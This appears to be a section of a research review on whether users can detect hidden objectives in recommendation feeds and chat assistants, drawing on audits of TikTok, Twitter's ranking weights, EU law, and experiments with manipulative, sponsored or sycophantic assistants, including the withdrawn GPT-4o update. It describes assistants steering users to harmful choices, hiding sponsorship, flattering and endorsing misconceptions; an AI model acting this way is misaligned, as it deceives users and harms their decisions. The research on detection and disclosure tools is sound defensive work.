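Notices about ordinary posts raise a different problem, because there is no advertiser and the platform alone chooses what to show. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) tested the reasons TikTok gives for recommending a video. They compared these reasons with data about the videos and with the activity of sockpuppets, automated accounts whose every action the researchers controlled.

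Some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", appeared in every explanation. Many other reasons conflicted with what the account had done. For example, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never commented on anything.

The 34% applies to one false reason on one account, not to all TikTok explanations. The finding still matters because most users couldn't have made it. Someone who has never commented would recognise the reason as false, but someone who comments every day would find it plausible, even if the same faulty process had produced it. A user who did catch the error would learn that the explanation was unfaithful, but not what objective the feed was pursuing.

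An accurate version of the same notice might help a thoughtful user work out part of the feed's objective. People comment on videos that annoy them as well as on videos they enjoy, so a feed that recommends more of whatever someone comments on is treating an argument as a sign of interest. Milli and colleagues cite a December 2021 report that TikTok's algorithm predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. A user who reasoned from notices like those in the audit could reach a false conclusion about the objective.

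TikTok published a goal when it launched the tool. Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them* quotes the company's announcement: "Our goal is to serve a range of relevant and entertaining content." The post calls the tool a good but limited step, and compares its narrow scope with that of explanations for advertisements. TikTok's stated goal rules out very little, because a company could have written the same sentence whether it measured entertainment in minutes watched or by asking viewers the next morning.

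*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that audits of the platform reproduce poorly and that their findings hold only for a short time. The 34% figure is therefore better evidence that TikTok has given users false reasons than of how often it does so now.

### What the apps show now

In a more recent survey, *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) examined the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn. They recorded 210 "cues", places where an app disclosed or explained an automated decision or let the user respond to one. The cues concerned the ranking of ordinary posts, advertising, or enforcement of the platform's rules, including moderation.

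| Decision | Cues | Visible beside the item | Links to a history, log or public archive | Offers a way to contest the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking and recommendation | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertising | 67 | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Moderation and enforcement | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |

Ordinary posts fill most of a feed, and their ranking has the most cues, but few of these cues appear beside the post or give the user anything to check. Guo and Wei judged that 86% of them made the platform's decision easier to understand. Far fewer included evidence, such as a log of past activity, that would let a user check whether the explanation was true. A TikTok user who saw a list of their own comments beside the notice could have spotted the false reason at once.

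Guo and Wei also counted how many actions a user had to take to reach a cue. Notices in menus and information panels typically took two, settings pages four, and documentation five. Across all three kinds of decision, 41% of the cues gave a reason and 13% described the mechanism behind the decision. Mechanism descriptions are the closest category in their scheme to goal-level explanations, though an app can describe in some detail how it ranks posts without revealing what the ranking is for.

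Controls could help users test a feed. Someone who suspects that a feed promotes diet videos because they hold attention could press "see less" and check whether fewer appear. This test works only if they know what the button should do and for how long. About 40% of the cues let people hide an item, see less of something or change a preference, but only 9% of all cues described the scope or duration of the effect. Without that information, a user who sees diet videos return two weeks later can't tell whether the request failed or expired.

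Guo and Wei note that they didn't judge whether any explanation was faithful, and that their counts are a snapshot because apps vary by region, device and account.

### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires platforms that use recommender systems to set out the "main parameters" of the ranking in their terms and conditions, in plain language. The description must explain why the platform suggests certain information to a user, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. It must also tell users about any options they have to change the ranking. If a platform offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them easily from the part of the interface where the ranked content appears.

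Article 27 doesn't explicitly require platforms to disclose a feed's objective, so what users learn about it depends largely on how a company interprets the word "criteria". On a narrow reading, a video platform could list watch history, likes and language. A feed would use these inputs whether it maximized viewing time or satisfaction, so users would learn no more about its objective from the list than from "because you watch cooking".

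Article 27 also requires platforms to give reasons for the criteria's relative importance, and these could reveal more about the objective. If watch history counts for more than likes, an honest reason must refer to something that watch history predicts better. A company could write "It best predicts how long you will watch," which would come close to disclosing the objective, or "It helps us show you relevant content," which would not. The company could defend either sentence as a reason, so Article 27 would produce a useful goal disclosure only if regulators insisted on the more specific kind of answer. The independent audits that the law requires of the largest platforms might help to establish whether the published answer is true.

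The law requires the explanation to be in the terms and conditions, which is also a weakness because few people read them. In the survey by Guo and Wei, documentation took more steps to reach than any other kind of explanation. A user who wonders why they are still watching is unlikely to go through five steps to find out.

Article 38 may help users more. It requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, meaning the automated analysis of a person's data. Users can compare this version with their usual feed, much as Milli and colleagues used the chronological timeline as a baseline. Someone who uses each version for a week can judge which left them more satisfied and which kept them on the platform longer. The comparison is rough because the profiled feed is also tailored to their tastes, which may make it more satisfying.

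### What published ranking code reveals

Code can answer a question that a feed's output leaves open. The survey of Twitter users fits an algorithm that maximized engagement, but it would also fit one that aimed for satisfaction and was bad at predicting it for political tweets. Twitter's documentation points to the first account. In spring 2023, the company published much of its ranking code, along with the weights that one of its main ranking models used. The model predicted the probability of ten reactions to a tweet and added them up:

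score = sum of (weight × predicted probability) over the ten reactions

Six of the weights from April 2023 were:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| The user likes the tweet | 0.5 |
| The user retweets it | 1 |
| The user replies | 13.5 |
| The user replies and the author engages with the reply | 75 |
| The user gives negative feedback, such as asking to see less | −74 |
| The user reports the tweet | −369 |

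A reader can use these numbers to calculate how two tweets would rank. In an invented example, Tweet A is a pleasant photograph that the user has a 10% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to, so its score is 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185. Tweet B is provocative, with a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, so its score is 0.695. Tweet B ranks higher, although the user is less likely to like it. If there is also a 0.1% chance that the user will report Tweet B, its score falls to 0.326 and it still ranks higher. At 0.2%, its score falls below zero and Tweet A ranks higher.

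The weights partly reflect how rare each reaction is, so they do not directly show what Twitter valued. Twitter originally set them so that each reaction contributed about the same amount to an average score, and replies and reports are much rarer than likes. The company said it had since adjusted the weights to improve platform metrics, which it did not name. The code therefore reveals the proxy in unusual detail, but not the business goal for which Twitter tuned it.

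The score took account of complaints, so it partly reflected what users said they wanted. But none of the ten reactions was an answer to a question like the one Milli and colleagues asked, whether the user wanted to see more tweets like this. With both the code and the survey, an outsider can say with some confidence that the algorithm was optimizing for predicted reactions and that on political tweets this led it away from users' stated preferences, though either source alone would have left room for doubt.

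The code also doesn't let users calculate the score of a tweet in their own feed, because the probabilities come from trained networks and private data. A company can change the weights the day after it publishes them, and without something like a cryptographic proof, outsiders can't confirm that the published code is the code in use. Leaving out the weights would hide much more, because readers would know that replies count but not whether a reply outweighs a like, which determines which tweet ranks first in the example.

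Few users will read ranking code. Pamuk makes this objection to transparency about government algorithms in *Beyond Transparency*, and argues that technical disclosure gives more power to experts from private companies than to citizens or officials, and creates intermediaries who answer to nobody. Twitter's case is a little more hopeful because the important part of the disclosure was a short list of numbers, which a journalist could explain in a paragraph. Readers would still have to trust the journalist to mention how the company had set the numbers.

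### Reasons for one item, or effects of the whole feed

Most of the notices in these audits explain a single item, which some scholars think is the wrong focus. *Know your algorithm*, an article on personalised news, argues that media organisations should above all explain how personalisation affects a user's overall news diet and what part editorial values play in the algorithm. It finds practical and normative obstacles to explaining individual decisions.

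Pamuk reaches a similar conclusion about government systems. Counterfactual explanations, a popular proposal, tell people what would have to change for them to get a different result. An applicant refused a residence permit might learn that they need more money in the bank. Pamuk accepts that this helps people get what they want, but argues that it leaves them dependent on a system whose reasons they can't examine. In the most troubling example, a child-protection algorithm tells parents how to change their lives if they want to keep their child, and they have little choice but to obey. Whoever picks which change to suggest also gains power over what the recipient does. Pamuk wants governments to justify the system as a whole, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, in terms the public can understand.

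A feed has far less power over people than a child-protection agency, but part of the argument also applies to feeds. "Press 'not interested' to see fewer videos like this" tells users how to adjust to the feed but doesn't mention its objective. The evidence from Twitter also supports examining the feed as a whole, since a preference that shows up only across hundreds of tweets can't appear in an explanation of a single tweet.

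Pamuk sets out a good reply from defenders of counterfactual explanations before answering it. These explanations are easy to understand, don't require access to the model, and let people act at once. Someone recovering from an eating disorder who wants the diet videos to stop tonight needs a working control more than a chart of last month's viewing. A single decision, like the one on screen two of the invented feed, can also distinguish between two objectives when a summary of overall effects might fit both.

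Summaries are also easy to slant. A platform could accurately report an average satisfaction of four stars while hiding the fact that its feed keeps some users awake. It would also choose what to compare the feed with, and almost any feed looks good next to a random selection of videos.

The disagreement is partly about what users need the explanation for. A summary of the whole feed seems better suited to helping users notice that something is wrong, while a well-chosen comparison seems better suited to helping them name the objective. Counterfactual advice is most useful to people who have already decided what they want to change. Pamuk's criticism applies to explanations that tell people to behave differently. It applies less to the contrastive explanations that helped people reject unsuitable robot routes, because those compared the system's own options and the cost of each.

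A platform could combine the two approaches by reporting every case in which its predictions of ratings and watch time favored different videos. For example, a report might read: "Last month we showed you 600 videos. In 140 cases, we had another video that we expected you to rate higher. In 120 of those, we chose the one we expected you to watch for longer." The user would see a pattern across the whole feed and could inspect any of the 120 cases. The report would depend on honest predictions, and it would work only for a platform that predicts both ratings and watch time, as YouTube already does.

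## What users notice unaided when an assistant has a hidden objective

Chat assistants rarely show notices like those on social media feeds that explain why something was recommended, so users usually have only the conversation to go on. What users notice from the conversation alone is the baseline for judging any explanation. If one in five users spots a hidden objective without help, and one in five still does when given an explanation, the explanation has not improved detection.

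### Harmful advice that seemed helpful

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to make decisions with the help of a chat assistant. About half chose a product to buy, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication. The others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that didn't exist, one that went over budget, and one with a low initial price and continuing fees. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the assistant for at least ten turns.

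The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three assistants. The neutral one had instructions to serve the user. The manipulative one had instructions to steer the user towards a particular harmful option. It would score 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same objective and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency.

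| | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative, with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: decisions that shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: people who found the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Purchases: people who mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems: decisions that shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
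| Emotional problems: people who found the assistant helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Emotional problems: people who mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for harmful shifts in purchases with the first two assistants, but only the detailed figures add up to 100% with those for the other outcomes.

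Most people called the manipulative assistants helpful, even though those assistants led them to worse choices. People using the neutral assistant also made harmful shifts in more than a quarter of purchase decisions, so users couldn't have identified their assistant from a bad outcome alone.

The researchers asked participants for general impressions and counted those who brought up ulterior motives themselves, so some participants may have had suspicions they didn't write down. Across both kinds of decision, 23 of the 154 people with a manipulative assistant volunteered a suspicion (15%), compared with 1 of the 79 with a neutral one. If one assistant in ten were manipulative, these rates would make about 57% of such suspicions correct, but that estimate is shaky because it depends on a single false alarm. A comment that the assistant "seemed to have an ulterior motive" was enough to count,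 so the figures don't show how many people identified the hidden objective.

The tactics didn't increase harmful shifts. In purchasing decisions, more people mentioned an ulterior motive when the assistant had the tactics available (11 of 38) than when it didn't (5 of 38), but the difference isn't statistically significant. If the difference is real, people were reacting to the sales tactics, and a company could avoid suspicion by dropping them while keeping the hidden objective.

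Interviews with 12 people gave similar results. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found that an early version of their manipulative assistant was often so overt that participants recognized its intent on their own, so the researchers made it subtler for their main experiment. One participant had felt that it was pushing them but "didn't know how". All the participants had seen a warning after the assistant's third reply, which may have affected what they remembered noticing by themselves.

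### Blaming the question

A sycophantic assistant can be harder to detect than one that is trying to sell something, because it pushes users towards what they already think. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates new to machine learning to fix two faulty prediction programs. Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. When a student's question contained a misconception, the highly sycophantic chatbot tended to endorse it, while the other tended to correct it. The two performed about equally well on open questions without misconceptions.

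The students had 10 to 15 minutes for each program. On average, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and only 5% with the sycophantic one, a result statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. A similar proportion of their questions to each chatbot were misconceived, and they relied on both to a similar degree.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether they had noticed any differences between the two chatbots, without suggesting that there were any. Seven described something related to sycophancy, such as a chatbot that only confirmed their ideas. Five noticed other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and twelve noticed none, so 17 of the 24 (71%) missed the sycophancy. They also rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment.

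The students noticed some of the effects. They thought they had improved the program more with the less sycophantic chatbot, and rated it higher for suggesting alternatives. But many attributed the difference to their own prompts rather than to the chatbot. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. A user in an ordinary conversation has even less reason to suspect the assistant, because there is no second chatbot for comparison.

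Knowing that chatbots can be sycophantic wasn't enough for students to notice it either. When the interviewers raised the subject, 12 students described chatbots in everyday life that contradicted themselves to agree with the user. Eight of those 12 had not identified the sycophancy in the chatbot they had just used.

The 71% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 students. They also had little time and a demanding task, and one said they were too absorbed in the problem to notice a difference. But people often use assistants under those conditions.

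### Approval as a poor signal

People can perceive sycophancy when a questionnaire directs their attention to it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a set of ratings that both people and software can use. In every study, models instructed to be highly sycophantic scored higher on all three components of the scale. One component, excitement, was associated with favourable views of the model, so a user can notice the enthusiasm and simply enjoy it.

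In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants spontaneously described the assistant as objective, unbiased or neutral in 7% of open-ended comments about a sycophantic assistant and 8% of those about a less sycophantic one. The difference was not significant. Most people in both groups didn't mention neutrality, so the result is weak evidence of how neutral they thought the assistant was.

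Satisfaction ratings could even lead a company to choose the worse assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested the same model with four sets of instructions, which told it to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic, to be strongly sycophantic, or just to behave as usual. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, the model was accurate 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% when behaving as usual and 8.7% when told to be strongly sycophantic.

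They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of these versions and another 198 use one to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. Their ratings of the ordinary version and the two sycophantic ones did not differ significantly. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly either, so users in that task had no drop in quality to alert them.

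Each person used only one version, so they could not compare its answers with another's. The ratings don't prove that people failed to notice the sycophancy, since some may have noticed it and liked it. Either way, a company that trained on such ratings would have little reason to remove the sycophancy.

### Manipulative language and changed beliefs

Users often become suspicious because of how a message is worded, but wording is a poor guide to how much a conversation influences them. Shen and colleagues' study of hidden incentives produced PUPPET, a dataset of 1,035 conversations. The incentives included dependence, data extraction, sales, productivity at the expense of wellbeing, and influence over what people believe about a subject. Participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For example, someone who asked about loneliness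 rated the statement that AI can provide emotional or mental health support.

A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that a person would move towards the harmful belief. Ratings moved by an average of about 16 points in one direction or the other, but that average includes people whose assistant had no hidden incentive, so it doesn't measure the effect of having one.

The researchers then had a language model score every conversation on nine measures from earlier work on deception, manipulation and persuasion. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how much people's beliefs changed, and the correlation was weak (0.14). The measures of manipulative tactics and deception did not correlate significantly with belief change.

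Because software produced these scores, they can't show whether people who noticed the manipulation changed their minds less. They do cast doubt on whether users could protect themselves by learning a list of tactics, since a calm, reasonable conversation can change someone's mind far more than one full of flattery.

Two trained annotators also read a small sample. They chose the same tactic label for only 54 of 98 messages, but gave the same rating for how far the assistant pursued a hidden incentive in 13 of 17 conversations. These ratings almost perfectly separated the assistants with hidden incentives from those without. A single conversation can therefore contain the evidence, at least for a trained reader who has the whole transcript and is looking for an incentive. As with flawed image classifiers, people find it easier to confirm a problem they already suspect than to suspect one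 in the first place.

### How people catch sycophancy in ordinary use

Outside the laboratory, some users do become suspicious of an assistant and test it. Noshin and colleagues studied posts and comments by 54,014 users of r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, from the second half of 2025. Stock praise, such as calling a routine question "Beautiful", had alerted many users. Others ran small experiments. One proposed weak business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it endorsed them all. Some pretended to be a different person, and some gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, which criticized what ChatGPT had praised. Others noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answer when they rephrased the question.

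An invented example shows why a deliberately bad idea is such a good test. A user shows an assistant a business plan and thinks it equally likely that the assistant is honest or that it praises everything. An honest assistant would praise the plan only if it were good, and the user puts the chance of that at g. After hearing praise, the user should believe that the assistant praises everything with probability

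1 ÷ (1 + g)

Someone who is 90% sure the plan is good gets 53%, barely more than the 50% they started with, while someone who knows it is bad gets 100%. Praise is therefore least informative to the people who are most confident in a mistaken idea. The students in the experiment by Bo and colleagues had this problem because they didn't know which of their beliefs were misconceptions.

Users don't need to know the right answer to test an assistant by rephrasing a question. If an assistant supports a plan when the user seems to like it and opposes the same plan when the user seems doubtful, at least one of its answers follows the user's opinion rather than the plan's merits. But this test works only for objectives that depend on what the user thinks. An assistant sponsored by a hotel could appear consistent because it recommends that hotel however the traveller phrases the question.

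Users could discover the sponsor by comparing assistants, as long as the other assistant doesn't have the same one. Comparison is less reliable for detecting sycophancy, since companies train many assistants on people's approval and they may all flatter to some degree. A difference between two assistants also doesn't show which is at fault, because the more critical one may just be harsh. The students had two chatbots to compare and mostly missed the difference, perhaps because the task changed along with the chatbot. The Reddit users, by contrast, could use the same prompt each time.

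### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of users noticing a change in an assistant's objective came in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

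OpenAI hadn't announced its ChatGPT update in advance, but users noticed the change. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery, even for delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and thanked the people who had spoken up.

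The users who complained had information that a person in a single conversation lacks. Regular users remembered how ChatGPT had behaved the week before, and the change was sudden and large. They could also post their examples and find that strangers had received the same extravagant praise for quite different ideas. This gave them reason to doubt praise they might have believed if they had seen only their own conversations.

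Before the release, a small group of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions of a product, and seemed to like it. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that one version won such tests because users came back more often, although the internal team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic. OpenAI also says that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update because users responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The tests in effect measured which version people preferred, so users who preferred flattery still gave a valid answer. The experts were judging the model against a description of how it ought to behave.

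### Who complains

Public complaints can show that some users detected a problem, but not what share did. OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and nobody knows how many noticed the update and kept quiet, or enjoyed the praise and suspected nothing. The Reddit data have the same limitation. Noshin and colleagues found their posts by searching for 73 terms such as "sycophantic" and "flattery", which favours people who had already noticed something. They also warn that Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than the general population.

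False alarms are just as hard to count. One Reddit user wrote that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May were sycophantic. The user may have meant the version OpenAI restored at the end of April, or may have misremembered, and readers can't tell which. Not every user who noticed the behaviour considered it a fault. By the researchers' rough count, about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 9% expressed serious concern. Some people said the validation had helped them through a crisis. For them, an assistant that aims to reassure may not have the wrong objective.

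Users are also more likely to complain about objectives that leave visible traces. Absurd praise is easier to recognize in a screenshot than a slight preference for one hotel chain. If an assistant had shown that preference from the first day, its users would also have no earlier version to compare it with.

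## Tests of labels, warnings and disclosed incentives in conversation

If users seldom notice a hidden objective by themselves, a company or an independent developer could point it out. In 2026, three research teams tested ways of doing this on people talking to assistants that the teams had instructed to steer them. Labels in a bookshop had little effect on what people chose, but an interface that identified an assistant's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation prevented most of the assistant's effect on people's beliefs.

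Qiu and Mei (2026) report in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* that, as of May 2026, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot were placing labelled advertisements below their answers, and Google could also place them within its AI-written search summaries. Labels suit these advertisements because each one is a separate item. Qiu and Mei argue that a sponsor could also influence an answer's emphasis, the actions it encourages or, over time, the user's preferences. When a slant runs through a whole answer, there is no separate item to label.

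### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest used a chatbot based on one of five leading models.

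One version of the chatbot listed a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. Three other versions had instructions to push people strongly towards sponsored books. Of these, one hid the sponsorship, another hid it and tried to avoid arousing suspicion, and the third disclosed it with a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.

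| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot told to be subtle | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference an intervention makes to the chance that someone is recommended or selects a product:

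influence = P(product, with the intervention) − P(product, without it)

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the persuasive chatbot raised the rate by 41.2 percentage points without the warning and labels and by 35.5 points with them, so the disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence by about 14%.

The 5.7-point difference was not statistically significant, but labels could still be useful. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, and a 15.2-point fall would have removed more than a third of the influence. The comparison is also weaker than one within a single experiment, because Salvi and colleagues tested the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February.

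An analysis of the conversations suggests that the labels did so little because they disclosed the shop's interest in one book, but not that lukewarm descriptions of the others were part of the same sales pitch. The chatbot praised sponsored books, but it also added doubts and warnings about the others or described them briefly and flatly. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot talked down the alternatives in these ways, though these are correlations, since the researchers didn't control which tactics it used. The labelled chatbot used nearly the same tactics, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

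Some people may have understood the labels and chosen a sponsored book anyway. Sponsorship was random, so sponsored books were on average as good as the others, and people had no strong reason to avoid them. Their choosing sponsored books is therefore evidence that the chatbot influenced them, but not that they chose badly.

Participants could also give up their book for one dollar, a choice they made once before the researchers explained the experiment and again afterwards. The explanation reduced the share who kept their book by about five percentage points in both the labelled and the unlabelled group. Salvi and colleagues infer that people learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels. The explanation may instead have put people off by presenting the experiment as a study of manipulation.

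The share of people persuaded was 20.5 percentage points lower with the subtle chatbot than with the ordinary persuasive one, a much larger reduction than the labels achieved. Hiding its intentions made the chatbot less persuasive partly because it said more about the alternatives. But it still led many more people to sponsored books than the neutral chatbot did, and fewer of them noticed any bias than with the other persuasive versions.

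### What the detection score counts

After choosing a book, participants answered yes or no to a question about whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who answered yes selected the books the system had seemed to favour from a list of everything it had shown them. Each person's detection score was:

score = sponsored books selected ÷ all books selected

Participants who reported no bias scored zero, so a group's average score is roughly the share who reported bias multiplied by their average accuracy. For the unlabelled persuasive chatbot, that is 0.223 × 0.801, or 17.9%. With labels, accuracy among those who reported bias rose only from 80.1% to 87.3%, so most of the improvement in the average score came from more people reporting bias.

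The score may understate how many people were aware of the promotion. Someone who read the warning and saw every label might know which books the chatbot was promoting but still answer that they noticed no bias, because they consider openly labelled advertising normal. That person scores the same as someone who ignored the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may have noticed the labels without considering them when they judged the chatbot. Asking everyone which books had carried a label would have helped distinguish people who missed the labels from people who saw them but didn't consider the promotion biased.

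In other ways, the scoring is lenient. A person who selected one sponsored book and missed two others still scored 100%, and people in the labelled group could answer by remembering the labels. Participants also didn't have to explain what the chatbot was trying to do, so someone could identify the promoted book without realizing that the chatbot had also discouraged them from choosing the others.

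About 11% of people reported bias even when the chatbot had no instructions to persuade. If that were the false-alarm rate and one chatbot in ten were persuasive, only about 19% of suspicions about unlabelled chatbots would be correct. This estimate is rough because the neutral chatbot did favour sponsored books by listing them first.

### Warnings during the conversation

The AI Watchdog experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings from a cartoon dog that was separate from the assistant. When the dog barked, it named a suspected tactic, such as brand bias, and asked a question to make the user reconsider the exchange. It didn't identify a sponsor or the assistant's objective.

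Each of the five groups had 30 participants. Two groups read a briefing about manipulative tactics before talking to the assistant, and one of these also wrote an example. Two others received warnings during the conversation. One of these groups could dismiss the warnings, and the other had to answer them in writing. The fifth group had no help.

| Help given | Steered suggestions followed | Manipulative messages flagged |
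|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warnings reduced compliance significantly compared with no help. The effect was clearest in the choice of hotel. Half of the people without help chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those with dismissable warnings.

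The briefings may have helped too. Compliance was about 12 points lower with either briefing than with no help, but the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.073). With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects. It also didn't establish that the required reply made the warnings less effective, since the two warning groups did not differ significantly. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a reply might take attention away from the assistant's message, but they didn't measure attention.

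Eighty percent of participants flagged no manipulative messages. Flagging was voluntary, and participants may have seen little point in flagging a message after the dog had barked at it. This could help explain why the group that had to reply flagged fewest. But the warnings didn't increase awareness on a questionnaire either. Participants rated how present manipulation had been on a seven-point scale, and the average was 3.12 with dismissable warnings and 3.51 with no help, a difference that was not significant.

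People might have followed fewer suggestions because the warnings made them more cautious about everything the assistant said. The measure of compliance left out choices made after neutral messages, some of which triggered false alerts, so it can't show whether the warnings also discouraged people from following good suggestions.

### Disclosing tactics and hidden incentives

Smith and colleagues tested a much more detailed disclosure. In the main experiment, 488 people talked to an assistant that was trying to change their beliefs in a harmful direction. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Of the participants, 238 used an interface called DISARM, which identified the assistant's tactics and incentives, and the other 250 used an ordinary chat window.

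After the assistant's third reply, DISARM users saw a notice that the assistant could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labelled its pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users who clicked on a reply could see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, a sentence about how it might affect them and the hidden incentive it might serve. A summary listed the tactics and incentives so far and described what a healthier assistant would have done.

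Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true they thought a relevant statement was, from 0 to 100. Without DISARM, their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the assistant was promoting. With DISARM, they moved 3.3 points, 78% less. After accounting for differences between topics, DISARM reduced the shift by an estimated 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

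DISARM users also rated the advice as more biased than other participants did, averaging 5.55 compared with 4.30 on a seven-point scale. They trusted the assistant's intentions less (3.51 compared with 5.02) and reported a weaker intention to act on at least some of the advice (3.23 compared with 4.24).

### Why DISARM might work less well outside the laboratory

DISARM took its labels from a plan that the assistant made before writing each reply, which included at most one tactic and one incentive. A real protective tool monitoring a commercial chatbot would normally lack access to such a plan and would have to infer the tactic and incentive from the text of the conversation.

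Smith and colleagues tried labelling replies and found it unreliable. Two researchers independently labelled 100 replies, and their agreement was only moderate, with kappa values from 0.35 to 0.49. Kappa is 0 when people agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. A language model's labels matched theirs barely more often than expected by chance, with kappa values from 0.01 to 0.11, so the team stopped developing that approach.

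AI Watchdog's classifier also used only the text, yet its classifications matched the experiment's script for about 80% of messages. Its task was easier because it had to recognize five broad categories instead of 17 tactics and five incentives. Some of the manipulation was also obvious, such as the lopsided descriptions of the two Paris hotels. Software that can detect such obvious sales talk may still miss a calm argument that serves a sponsor.

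DISARM's benefit could also depend on the assistant's instructions to back off when users objected. If DISARM encouraged users to object, the assistant may have applied less pressure for the rest of the conversation, which would partly explain the smaller change in belief. A commercial assistant might keep pushing after users object.

The experiment did not include an honest assistant, so it can't show how people would respond to a false warning. They might read the highlighted phrase and dismiss the warning, or reject good advice. Distrust may have spread beyond the assistant in the experiment. Among DISARM users, agreement that AI assistants in general have users' best interests at heart fell from 4.61 to 4.18 on the seven-point scale. Agreement hardly changed among other participants, although they too had learned by then that their assistant was manipulative.

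### Detection without resistance, and resistance without detection

| Experiment | Disclosure | Detection or suspicion | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Warning and labels | Detection score rose from 17.9% to 35.1% | Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5% (not significant) |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Dismissable warnings | Flagging was 3.7% without and 4.3% with warnings (not significant) | Compliance fell from 71.7% to 53.7% |
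| Smith and colleagues | Tactics and incentives | Rating of advice as biased rose from 4.30 to 5.55 out of 7 | Belief change fell from 15.3 to 3.3 points |

Labels nearly doubled the detection score without significantly changing people's choices, while the dog's warnings changed choices without measurably increasing detection.

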